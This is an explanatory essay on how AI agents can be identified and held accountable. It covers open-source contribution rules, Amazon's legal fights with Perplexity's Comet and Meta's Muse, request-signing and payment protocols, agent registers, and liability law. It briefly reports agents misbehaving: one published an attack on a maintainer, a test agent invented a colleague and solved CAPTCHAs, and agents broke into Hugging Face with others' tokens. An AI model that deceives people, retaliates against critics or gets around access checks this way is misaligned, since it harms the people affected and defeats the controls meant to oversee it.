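Some projects ask contributors to disclose their use of AI. Ghostty, a terminal program, has done so since August 2025. Disclosure takes little effort and helps maintainers decide how to spend their time. But Shambaugh knew to close MJ Rathbun's request because its website disclosed that it was an agent. An agent that hid this might have had its code reviewed. The AISI agent, which invented a colleague, would probably not have disclosed that it was an AI. A disclosure rule therefore mainly identifies AI use by honest contributors, though it also gives a project clear grounds to exclude anyone it catches lying.

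matplotlib asks for more. It requires a human in the loop for any new code, who can show that they understand the changes, according to the copy of Shambaugh's first post in Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The Linux kernel's guidelines have a similar rule. Contributors may credit an AI tool, but only a human may add the "Signed-off-by" line that takes responsibility for a change. Under such rules, a maintainer with a question has someone to ask. The weakness is that the human may be only another account, and an agent can now explain a small code change about as well as most people. The rules also cover only the contribution. MJ Rathbun published its attack on its own website, where matplotlib's policy had no force.

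GitHub can act across projects. Its terms of service allow each person one free personal account and one machine account, and make the person who sets up the machine account responsible for what it does. Under those terms MJ Rathbun always had a responsible human, but GitHub does not normally check who that is. GitHub also lets projects temporarily block accounts less than a day old, but this would not have stopped MJ Rathbun's account, which was created ten days earlier. Projects can also temporarily admit only people who have contributed before, which would have stopped the account but also every newcomer. CAPTCHAs, the sign-up puzzles meant to keep programs out, are a weak barrier too. In the AISI test, GPT-5.6 Sol got past four of them and registered with six internet services.

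Vouching may be the most promising of these measures for a small project. In February 2026, Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, released Vouch, a tool that lets a project require someone it trusts to vouch for a newcomer before the newcomer contributes. Douceur's objection applies, since one careless or dishonest voucher can let in many false names. The project can reduce the damage by holding vouchers responsible for those they admit, much as the party that introduces a new key in Horton remains responsible for it. Vouching puts beginners who know nobody in the project at a disadvantage.

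### The case for pseudonymous contributors

Shambaugh wants public policy to go further by making agents traceable to their operators and requiring platforms to enforce this. Enforcement would need some way to tell agents from people, and the simplest is to make everyone prove who they are. That would end free software's long tradition of accepting good work from people who don't give their real names. Some of them are hiding their identity from an employer who forbids outside projects, a government that would punish them, or a stalker.

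MJ Rathbun's slogan, "Judge the code, not the coder", is reasonable for finished code, which anyone can read and test without knowing its author. But it doesn't account for the reviewer's time. Shambaugh was offering an hour of teaching to a person who might stay with the project, and the value of that hour depended on who received it. A maintainer also cannot test for everything, as the xz backdoor showed.

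The dispute showed that using a real name can be dangerous. The agent could build its case against Shambaugh because he had contributed under his own name for years. He had already removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and he believes most people would have been less prepared. Requiring real names would give the next such agent more material about every contributor it disagreed with. Shambaugh declined to publish his clues about the operator because he did not want to start a witch hunt.

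Friedman and Resnick proposed a compromise in which a trusted body would check that each person receives only one pseudonym for a given community, using cryptography so that it never learns which pseudonym went to whom. The holder stays anonymous but cannot come back under a second name. If GitHub had required such a pseudonym for every account, and every agent had run under its operator's pseudonym, matplotlib could have permanently excluded MJ Rathbun's operator without learning who they were. The AISI agent also could not have supplied its own reviewer unless it had stolen or bought somebody else's pseudonym.

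A permanent pseudonym is harsh on a nineteen-year-old who behaves badly once and can never start afresh, so a community would need some way to forgive. The pseudonym also doesn't help someone in Shambaugh's position get a correction or damages unless somebody knows the name behind it and is willing, or obliged, to reveal it.

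## Amazon and shopping agents: identifying an agent to a website

The matplotlib maintainers knew that MJ Rathbun was an agent because its website identified it as one. An online shop often can't tell whether a visitor is an agent. A shopping agent can log in to a customer's account through an ordinary browser, and its clicks then look like the customer's own. Amazon has fought two companies over whether such an agent must identify itself.

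### Perplexity's Comet

Comet is a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in agent, the Assistant, can search Amazon and place orders from a customer's account. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Amazon asked Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store about a year before taking legal action. Perplexity agreed, but then began sending agents to the store again through Comet. Amazon sued in November 2025.

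Amazon's terms require an agent to identify itself, for example in its *user-agent string*, a line of text in each request that names the software making it. The terms also restrict agents to the site's public pages, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Amazon alleged that Perplexity's browser, Comet, broke both rules. One point in the complaint, according to the blog Educated Guesswork, is that Comet presents itself as Google's Chrome. This is weaker evidence of deception than it sounds, because Perplexity built Comet on Chrome's open-source code, and other browsers built on that code also call themselves Chrome. But Reuters reported that Amazon also alleged Perplexity had deliberately configured the software not to identify the agent.

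Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which deal openly with restaurants and accept a restaurant's decision not to take part. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* summarises Perplexity's reply that an agent has the permissions of the user it works for. On this view, if Alice may buy a kettle from her account, her agent may buy it for her. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity also called the suit an attempt to protect advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs".

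An agent that obeyed the first of Amazon's rules would still have conflicted with the second, because a shopper's account is not a public page. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). The dispute over the string was therefore also about whether Amazon could refuse an agent that its customer had chosen.

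### Who "accesses" Amazon?

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against accessing computers without authorization. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces her reasoning to *Power Ventures*, a case Facebook won against a company that kept entering users' accounts with their consent after Facebook told it to stop. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the customer data it obtained and denied its request for a $1 billion bond from Amazon, according to PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from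 Amazon's accounts*.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction on 4 August. It held that Perplexity probably did not "access" Amazon's computers (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). According to the ruling, the Assistant takes screenshots in the customer's browser and sends them from the customer's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). The court therefore treated the customer as the one who accesses Amazon and the Assistant as a tool. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group which had joined Mozilla and others in a brief supporting Perplexity, called this conclusion legally and technically correct (EFF).

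The ruling concerned only one law and a temporary ban, so it did not give shopping agents a general right of entry. Amazon can still argue that agents break its contract with customers if they don't identify themselves. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026).

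According to Eslinger (2026), in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, a federal judge dismissed part of the amended suit on 1 December but let the claims about Comet on iPhones and iPads proceed. The appeals court's reasoning could lead to a different result for a mobile version if Perplexity's servers, rather than the customer's device, connected to Amazon. The courts have not yet decided whether Comet must identify itself.

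If the customer is the one accessing the site, the customer may also be responsible for that access. Amazon at first suspended the accounts of people who used Comet, then reversed the suspensions. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* suggests that suspension may have been the more appropriate legal remedy, because a principal is liable for an agent's conduct. But suspension is hard on a shopper who doesn't know what a user-agent string is and can't see what Comet puts in one. IAPP also cites Ryanair's case against Booking Holdings, in which a court held that a company directing someone else's unauthorized access may itself be liable.

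### Meta's Muse

On 8 September 2026, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that reads email, makes reservations and shops. By October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up (Herrera, 2026, *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade*). Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began showing Muse users a pop-up about "an unauthorized AI agent".

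Constantin collected several reasons that Amazon gave. Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Amazon also accused Muse of scraping account data and of bypassing the personalised parts of its pages, so that shoppers saw products that were not based on their own history.

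Meta had already said in its launch announcement that passwords and payment details go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. But an agent that never sees Alice's password can still read her order history once it has logged in. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta's AI shopper out of the digital mall* reports that Muse also asks the user before taking sensitive actions, and that a second agent, Sentinel, has to approve whatever Muse sends online. These protections are sensible for the customer, but Amazon cannot check any of them from outside, and they don't answer the complaint about identification.

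Muse may also have a weaker legal position than Comet. Meta says Muse runs inside a secure virtual machine. If that machine belongs to Meta and makes the connection to Amazon, Meta will find it harder to argue that its customers access the store and Meta does not.

According to SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace*, the identification rule that Amazon accuses Muse of breaking only requires an agent to include a snippet of text in its web requests. Amazon recognised Muse without the snippet by what Infosecurity Magazine calls fingerprinting its traffic patterns, a resource-intensive method that stops working when the patterns change.

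### Why a label is not enough

Suppose Alice asks her shopping agent for a kettle, and the agent visits a shop that welcomes agents from known companies. If the shop relies on a text label to identify them, anyone can copy a trusted company's label and get the same treatment, including a criminal trying out stolen passwords. An honest agent that the shop doesn't want can also leave its label off.

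Web Bot Auth replaces the label with a signature. Engineers at Cloudflare, which runs security services for websites, and Google drafted it, and an IETF working group took it up in 2025. It uses RFC 9421, a general standard for signing parts of a web request:

1. The agent's operator creates a key pair. It keeps the private key and publishes the public one in a file at a standard address on its own website.
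2. For each request, the agent or its gateway puts certain parts of the request into a short text and signs this text with the private key.
3. The agent sends the request with the signature and a list of the parts it signed.
4. The shop fetches the public key from the operator's website, or uses a copy it saved earlier. It rebuilds the short text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.

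Here is a request for the kettle's page, with the long random-looking values shortened:

```
GET /kettles/412 HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
User-Agent: ExampleShopper/2.1
Signature-Agent: "https://agents.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796126400;expires=1796126460;
    keyid="poqkLG...";alg="ed25519";
    nonce="e8N7S2...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0SqOw...:
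```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The website where the operator publishes its key |
| "@authority" | The site that the request is for, here shop.example |
| created, expires | The time of signing and the time limit, here one minute from noon UTC on 1 December 2026 |
| keyid | A hash of the public key, so that the shop can find the right one in the file |
| alg | The signature method |
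| nonce | A random value that lets the shop refuse a second copy of the same request |
| tag | The purpose of the signature |
| Signature | The result of signing the chosen parts and all the settings in Signature-Input |

A thief who copied this request could not use it at another shop, because the signature covers the site's name. The signature doesn't cover the page the agent asked for or the User-Agent line, which is still only a label. For an order, the operator should also sign the page's address and a hash of the order. If the operator later claimed the agent had asked for two kettles, the shop could show that the agent had asked for twenty.

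### What the signature proves

The shop learns that someone with the private key for agents.example signed this request within the last minute. It can then set rules for that operator, or contact the operator when something goes wrong.

The signature doesn't identify the customer. The shop can see whose account the agent has logged in to, but a thief could have sent the agent. The signature also doesn't identify the instance of the agent, because an operator may sign for thousands of copies with one key. And the shop can't tell from the signature whether Alice wanted the kettle or had set a limit of €60.

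The operator may also be hard to find. A web domain costs a few euros, so a dishonest operator can publish a key on one domain, misbehave, and start again on another. The scheme works best for operators with a reputation to protect, such as Meta.

Signing requests also works better for agents that run on the operator's own servers than for browsers such as Comet, which run on users' computers. If Perplexity put the same private key in every copy of Comet, any user could extract it and sign requests as Perplexity. To prevent this, Perplexity would have to sign each request on its servers or give every installation its own key.

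### A signed permission to buy

Payment companies have tried to supply the missing evidence about the customer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses *mandates*, signed statements of what a customer has agreed to buy. If Alice is present when the agent finds a kettle, the shop signs the contents and price of the basket, and Alice approves it with a key on her phone. If she wants the agent to buy while she is asleep, she signs an instruction in advance with conditions such as the €60 limit, and the agent may buy when an offer meets them. A further mandate shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether Alice was present.

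Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced the following month, is closer to Web Bot Auth. The agent signs its requests and tags each one as browsing or paying. It can also include payment details and information that helps the shop recognise the customer. The shop looks up the agent's key in a directory that Visa runs of agents it has approved.

| Scheme | Who signs | What the shop learns | What it still has to take on trust |
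|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The agent's operator | Which operator's key signed the request | The customer's consent |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's operator, with a key that Visa lists | That Visa has approved the agent, and which customer it claims to serve | That the customer asked for this purchase |
| AP2 | The shop and the customer | The basket or the conditions that the customer approved | That the customer understood what she was signing |

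AP2 gives Alice the best evidence in a dispute. In the OAuth schemes described earlier, a server confirms that she logged in and clicked "approve", whereas an AP2 mandate carries a signature that covers the price. If the agent pays €85 for the kettle, anyone with the mandate can see that it went over her limit. An advance instruction is weaker than approval of a particular basket, though. "A quiet kettle for at most €60" leaves the agent to judge what counts as quiet, and software can easily check only the price, so a noisy kettle for €59 would pass.

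A mandate also does little to identify the agent that used it, so a shop that wants to block a badly behaved agent would still need a signature from the operator. Using both kinds of scheme works better than using either alone.

### How many agents identify themselves

Very few agents currently identify themselves verifiably to websites. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026), an article by an outside contributor to VentureBeat, reports that Arkose Labs found no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented in 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate.

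Arkose sells tools for detecting bots and fraud, so it benefits if businesses believe they cannot recognise agents on their own. It also used its own software to classify which visits came from agents and which of those were legitimate. If some agents were misclassified as people, the count omits them and the true undisclosed share could be even higher. But an agent that honestly gives its name in a text label may count as undisclosed, because nobody can verify the label. The figure is therefore a better measure of how rare signatures are than of how many agents hide their identity.

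*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also points to this conclusion, and it is independent: Staufer and colleagues had no detection software to sell. The Index examined 30 prominent agents, mostly through public documentation, and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only one it found that cryptographically signed its web requests. The Index counts products, so an agent with millions of users weighs the same as one with a few thousand. It came out before Muse, and it cannot confirm Arkose's percentage.

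Arkose also classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots. A shop that blocked every agent without a verified identity would therefore turn away many real customers.

### Does identification help Amazon shut out rivals?

A dominant shop has commercial reasons to want agents to identify themselves. Once every agent has to sign its requests, the shop can block a competitor's agents with one line in a settings file. Amazon earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, and an agent that goes straight to a product skips the adverts. Amazon allows no outside agents to buy in its store while it develops its own, according to TechCentral.ie's *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta’s latest AI agent*. It had already blocked web crawlers from OpenAI, Google and others by late 2025, when Modern Retail (2025) quoted an industry consultant as saying that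 Amazon wants to be "the front door" of online shopping.

The talks between Amazon and Meta support this suspicion. Herrera reports that in November the companies were mainly negotiating over advertising and how to handle search results. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that month that outside agents would have to offer a "fair exchange of value". Meta could identify its agent by adding a snippet of text, which suggests that identification is not the main obstacle.

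The companies that verify agents could gain similar power. Anyone can publish a key under Web Bot Auth, but few shops will investigate thousands of unfamiliar domains. Most will probably rely on a list from a company such as Cloudflare or Visa. If a small developer cannot get onto the list, shops may treat its agent like an attacker.

Defenders of identification can answer that Amazon blocked Muse without a signature to identify it, so anonymity doesn't protect agents from a shop determined to block them. Anonymity mainly hurts agents at shops that would admit some of them but can't tell a shopper's assistant from a password thief. Infosecurity Magazine adds that without a shared protocol, every developer has to build a separate arrangement for each site. Signing also doesn't have to compromise customers' privacy, because the operator signs and the customer's name is left out.

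This is a good answer for an ordinary shop, which loses a sale when it turns an agent away. It is less convincing for Amazon, whose terms kept even self-identified agents out of customers' accounts, and better signatures won't change those terms. A competition authority could require a dominant shop to admit rivals' agents on the same terms as its own. Signatures would make that rule easier to enforce, because the authority could see which agents the shop had refused.

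Amazon says it already follows the rule it wants Meta to follow. According to Digital Trends, Amazon's own agent for buying from other shops identifies itself and lets brands opt out. Although the rule is formally the same, a small brand that opts out makes Amazon's agent only slightly less useful, while an agent that cannot shop at Amazon is much less useful to Alice.

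## Registers and liability law: attaching a responsible person to an agent

A shop can block an agent it distrusts, but Alice, whose hotel room cost €240 more than her limit, needs someone she can sue. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, explains that a court can hear a case only against a defendant within its jurisdiction, and that the claimant usually starts the case by delivering papers to the defendant's registered address. The booking agent has no such address, and a cryptographic key doesn't give it one.

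Courts have long dealt with parties that are not human. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper by Shruti Rajagopalan whose examples include the corporation, the Hindu idol and the river. She argues that each has acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace, whereas an AI agent may have no such human. A claimant therefore needs to know from the start who owns the agent. The agent's identity can later help show that this owner's software caused the loss.

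### What an agent's identifier would record

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an ID, consisting of a unique identifier and linked information. The identifier could have two parts, such as "booker-7:2291", with the first naming the system and the second the instance. The ID would link to the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that started this one or that it started. If a scammer's agent starts sub-agents to make phone calls, investigators could follow these links from one call back to the first agent. The user's name would be visible only where the stakes are high, and perhaps only to the authorities.

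The service that deals with the agent would have to check that nobody altered the ID on the way, that the supposed issuer created it, and that it belongs to this agent and not to one that copied it. Signatures can help with all three, but the service still has to trust the issuer. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that the certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

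The 2025 paper also describes *identity binding*, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent. The link doesn't have to be public. An intermediary could hold the name and reveal it when someone has a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) build on this idea in a proposal from a workshop that August. A third-party registry would give each registered agent pseudonymous identifiers that only the registry could trace to the responsible person. It would also hold a profile of the agent, including the model it uses and what it may do.

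The proposals differ most in what they would refuse an unregistered agent.

| Proposal | What it records | Who checks | What happens to an agent without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, 2024 | The instance, its system's documentation and incidents, and related agents | Services, and later investigators | Slower service, and perhaps no large payments |
| Hadfield | An accountable person or company that can receive legal papers | Anyone who does business with the agent, as a legal duty | Nobody may lawfully do business with it |
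| Hadfield and colleagues | A pseudonym, with the name and profile held by a registry | Each business, as thoroughly as it chooses | Each business decides |

The third proposal is the easiest to try because it could start without new legislation. Its weakness, as Hadfield's paper indicates, is that a private registry can manage relations only among its participants. Hugging Face, for example, had no agreement with the agents that broke into it. Hadfield argues that the register has to be public to cover strangers in that position.

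### Number plates and company registers

Advocates of agent IDs often compare them to vehicle number plates. A plate works because a car is a single object with the plate fixed to it, and because the car has to use roads where police and cameras can read the plate. A criminal can copy a plate, but cameras can expose the fraud by recording the same number in two distant cities at almost the same time.

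Neither condition holds for software. The booking company's 3,000 instances legitimately run in 3,000 places at once, so seeing the same identifier twice proves nothing unless each instance has its own. Agents can also split into different versions or merge, and Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to work for agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. Links between agents are easy to break, because a user can paste an old conversation into a new instance, which then behaves like the old one but has no recorded connection to it. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) adds that a key does not guarantee who operates an agent or that its code is unaltered. It proposes checking the operator's biometrics and producing a cryptographic proof of which program ran.

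Company registration is a better model because a company, like an agent, has no body. Its founders file a name, an address and the name of someone who will accept legal papers. A person with a claim can then sue the company without tracking down its shareholders. Banks help enforce registration, as roadside cameras do for cars. They face penalties if they open an account for a business without checking that it has registered, so an unregistered company struggles to operate. For agents, payment services, cloud providers or telephone companies would do the checking, and a regulator could stop a dangerous agent by suspending its registration.

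Arbel and colleagues would go further and let AI agents run a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which could own property, sign contracts and be sued, but would need identifiable human owners. Each official act would carry the A-corp's digital certificate, and an act without the certificate would not count as the A-corp's. That rule suits contracts better than break-ins, because an agent that breaks into a neighbour's network has no reason to present a certificate, and investigators would still have to trace it by other means. According to Hadfield and colleagues, Argentina's Congress was considering a bill along these lines in August 2026, and Delaware had introduced a similar one in July.

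### A register without a registrar

Some engineers want a register that no company or government controls. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, arguing that no central office could keep up with agents that are copied and deleted at machine speed across platforms that don't trust each other. Their register uses *decentralised identifiers* (DIDs), which anyone can create from a cryptographic key. A DID leads to a document containing the matching public key, so its holder can prove control of the DID by signing a message. A blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together, would store the DIDs and a hash of each agent's model.

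They define ownership and delegation as separate records. An ownership record pairs an agent with the human who is responsible for it. A delegation record says that this human allows the agent to do a particular thing between two times. An agent *a* may use permission *p* for owner *u* at time *t* only if every condition on the right holds:

$$\mathrm{Authorized}(u,a,p,t) \iff (u,a)\in \mathrm{Own}\ \wedge\ \exists\, t_1,t_2: \big[(u,a,p,t_1,t_2)\in \mathrm{Del}\ \wedge\ t_1\le t\le t_2\big]\ \wedge\ \neg\,\mathrm{Revoked}(u,a,p,t)$$

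In words, *u* owns the agent, *u* has granted the permission, the permission has started and not expired, and *u* has not revoked it.

Revocation takes time because the computers that maintain the ledger have to agree on it. In the paper's example, Alice lets her trading agent trade up to $50,000 for 30 days. Any trade above $10,000 has to wait 64 blocks, about 13 minutes, and a revocation takes about 20 blocks to become final. Alice therefore has less than nine minutes after the agent submits such a trade to notice a problem and revoke the permission. If she revokes it 50 blocks after the trade is submitted, the revocation becomes final after 70 blocks, six blocks after the trade is due to go through.

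The definitions fit a person who owns one trading agent better than they fit a hotel booking. The owner has to be human, so the booking company would need to put an employee's name in the register. The owner must also be the person who grants the permission. Alice doesn't own the booking agent, so she can't authorise it under the formula. The formula also doesn't provide for one agent delegating to another.

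Ramil and colleagues also acknowledge that if a pseudonymous owner's agent causes a loss, their system can prove who is liable but cannot make that person pay more than the collateral already locked in the system. The proof may identify the owner only by a DID, and a court cannot deliver papers to the owner unless someone has linked the DID to a real name and address.

### When a registered agent changes hands

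Ramil and colleagues define no procedure for selling an agent. *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, allows such sales. Each agent is a unique token with its own number, and whoever owns the token owns the agent and can transfer it or let an operator manage its registration. The standard's reference contracts went live in January 2026, and the blogger Giri puts the number of registered agents at about 20,000.

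Suppose agent 512 overcharges Alice on 20 May. Its owner, Northbook, sells it to Southbook on 1 June, and Alice complains on 10 June. If she looks up the current owner, she finds Southbook, which had nothing to do with her booking. Under ordinary legal principles, Northbook is still liable for the overcharge, just as a driver who sells a car is still liable for a crash they caused before the sale. The two companies can agree in the sale contract which of them ultimately bears the cost, but they normally can't take away Alice's claim against Northbook without her consent.

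The blockchain keeps a history of transfers, so Alice can see which account held the token on 20 May, but she still has to learn who controlled that account. According to RNWY, a transfer also clears the agent's registered payment wallet, and the field stays empty until the new owner verifies a wallet. This keeps customers from paying the seller by mistake. But the agent's number stays the same, so Southbook could buy a good reputation it hadn't earned.

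A related proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, makes the search harder. It ties an agent to a second token, whose owner controls the agent. When the second token changes hands, the ownership record in *ERC-8004* stays the same. Alice would have to know about the link and check the second token's history as well, or she might sue the wrong party.

If agent 512 overcharges another customer on 5 June because of a fault that already existed in May, Southbook is the natural defendant, since it was running the agent. Southbook might then claim against Northbook under the sale contract, but only if it can show that the fault predates the sale. A register would help if it recorded the agent's exact configuration on the day of the transfer and both owners' real names. A forum thread on *ERC-8004* mentions a draft, ERC-8226, in which a verified principal would give an agent authority with a time limit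 and a spending cap. This would identify the person who granted the authority, who may not be the token's owner.

### Which rules are binding

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule as *Civil Code section 1714.46*. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as Baker Botts notes.

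The rule doesn't make anyone automatically liable, and the claimant still has to prove her case. Defendants may dispute what caused the harm or argue that they could not have foreseen it. PolicyRisk adds that they may present evidence that somebody else was at fault, which matters a great deal when several companies' agents handled the task. The word "used" also covers customers, so if the hotel sued Alice in California, she could not defend herself by saying that her planner had acted on its own.

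Section 1714.46 helps only a claimant who has already found a defendant, because it doesn't require agents to have IDs or require owners to register.

Singapore's framework addresses identity, but only as advice. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes it as guidance for organisations, and CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide. The government updated it in May, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). According to Mondaq's summary, each agent should have a unique identity tied to a supervising agent or a user. If the supervisor is another agent, a company that follows this advice still has to record which person is responsible for the supervisor.

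| Measure | Binding? | What it does about identity |
|---|---|---|
| California's section 1714.46 | Yes | Nothing directly, but it removes one excuse from a known defendant |
| Singapore's framework | No | Recommends a unique identity for each agent |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Yes | Requires that people know they are dealing with an AI, though not which one |
| Argentine and Delaware bills | Not when Hadfield and colleagues wrote in August 2026 | Would create a legal entity that agents could run |

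Hadfield notes that China registers algorithms and chatbots, while the United States had no registration rules specifically for AI when she wrote. Registering a chatbot identifies only the product, so Alice would still need to find out which company had used it to book her room.

### Alice's claim

Suppose Alice sues in California. Alice, the hotel, the planner's company, the booking company and the payment firm all have an interest in the €240. The outcome would depend on their contracts, but the general rules show what each would need to prove. In agency law, only a person or a company can be an agent, so a court would normally treat the software as a tool and ask whom the company using it was acting for.

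| Claim | What the claimant has to show | Does it depend on which instance acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel against Alice, if she refuses to pay | She authorised the price, or led the hotel to believe that she had | No |
| Alice against the planner's company, for breach of contract | It promised to keep to her limit and didn't | No |
| Planner's company against the booking company, for breach of contract | It passed on the limit | No, but it needs a record of the message |
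| Alice against the booking company, for negligence | It owed her a duty of care, and its carelessness caused her loss | Possibly |
| Alice against the payment firm, for a refund | She didn't authorise the charge | No |

Agency law governs the hotel's claim. Alice authorised up to €400, so the higher price doesn't bind her unless her own conduct gave the hotel good reason to think she had agreed to it. If the booking came with a signed permission that stated the limit, the hotel can hardly say it was misled. But if Alice learns the price and stays in the room, a court may find that she accepted it.

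Alice's best claim is probably against the planner's company, because she has a contract with it. If its terms promise that the app will respect her spending limit, she needs only her original request and the card statement to prove it broke that promise, whether the planner dropped the limit or the booking agent ignored it. The claim is weaker if the terms promise only reasonable care, as a cautious company's would, because she then has to show what the company did wrong.

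Negligence is the hardest claim for Alice to win. She has no contract with the booking company, and courts often refuse to award damages in negligence to someone who has lost only money. If the court allows her claim, the company can't use its agent's autonomy as a defence, but it can argue that the limit never reached it. Alice has to prove a specific failing, for example that the company released an update without testing it. If only some of its 3,000 instances had the update, she needs to know whether the instance in her case was one of them. This is the only claim in the table that could fail because the instance can't be identified.

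Whether she gets a refund depends on the terms of her permission. If it covered "charge this card" without naming an amount, the payment firm can argue that she authorised the charge. If it specified €400, the firm should have refused the €640 charge, whichever agent presented the permission.

A missing record can do more damage than an unidentified owner. If neither Alice's phone nor the planner's company kept her request, she may be unable to prove that she ever set a limit, which would make it much harder to recover the €240 from anyone. If only the message between the two agents is lost, Alice can still win against the planner's company, but the company can't recover the money from the booking company. The same happens if the planner hired an unowned agent that nobody can trace. Making the planner's company bear that loss seems fair, since it chose the agent and Alice didn't. It also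 gives the company a reason to deal only with agents whose owners it can find.

Few people would go to court over €240, so a refund from the payment firm is worth more to Alice than a strong case against a software company.

### Agents that never register

Criminals won't register their agents voluntarily, so Hadfield proposes putting the legal duty on whoever deals with the agent. An unregistered agent then couldn't easily open a bank account or sell anything. This works when the agent needs something from a law-abiding business. But the agents that entered Hugging Face used other people's access tokens and a machine that someone else had rented and left open, so they never had to register for anything.

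Hadfield and colleagues warn that the duty could also push agents shut out of ordinary banking toward cryptocurrencies, where no one has to check identities. They suggest that AI companies train models to refuse such currencies unless a human tells them otherwise. That could restrain a model that misbehaves on its own, but a criminal owner would tell the model to use them.

People other than the owner can also benefit from an ID. Chan and colleagues note that an owner could lend one, though owners may be reluctant because the borrower could ruin its reputation. An agent with an ID could also buy something and pass it on, as an adult might buy alcohol for a minor, and this is hard to track or prevent. If a thief uses a stolen ID, the register will still list the owner, who is innocent but may lack the money or expertise to prove it. Chan and colleagues therefore advise investigators not to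 treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

Strict rules also burden honest people. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer has no provider to issue its ID, and could lose access to services if every business demanded one. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic issuing service, like the one that gives websites free security certificates. This would make IDs easy to get, but they would be of little use to a court unless the service also verified the agent's owner.

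In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach proposes giving owners who register limited liability, so that they risk only what they put into the venture, as shareholders do. This might attract honest owners who would otherwise not bother to register. Courts could still make owners who abuse the protection pay personally, a remedy known in company law as *piercing the veil*.

### Owners who cannot pay

Limited liability can leave victims largely uncompensated even when they know whom to sue. Suppose a registered company with €5,000 in the bank runs the invoice agent that sent €90,000 of a furniture maker's money to a stranger. The furniture maker can sue the company but will recover at most €5,000, before legal costs. Hadfield and colleagues accept that giving agents legal personhood could let people escape liability by shifting it onto an agent.

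One remedy is to require money in advance. Ramil and colleagues' locked collateral could easily cover Alice's €240, but a deposit large enough for the worst thing an agent might do would keep most small developers out. Hadfield says that agents with legal personhood would need assets or insurance. Insurance is more practical for rare, large losses, because many owners share the cost. Car registration works partly because drivers in many countries must carry insurance, so an injured person can recover money even if the driver has none.

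An insurer could also be the party behind an agent's ID. Chan and colleagues' 2025 paper mentions insurers among those who might assume some responsibility for an agent's actions. The payment service could then check that a policy covers the charge without learning the owner's name, and Alice could claim from a solvent company. The insurer would have its own reasons to demand good records and to charge more for an agent that can spend without limit. But it would first need enough data on agents' mistakes to set a price, and a policy might exclude deliberate crimes by the owner.
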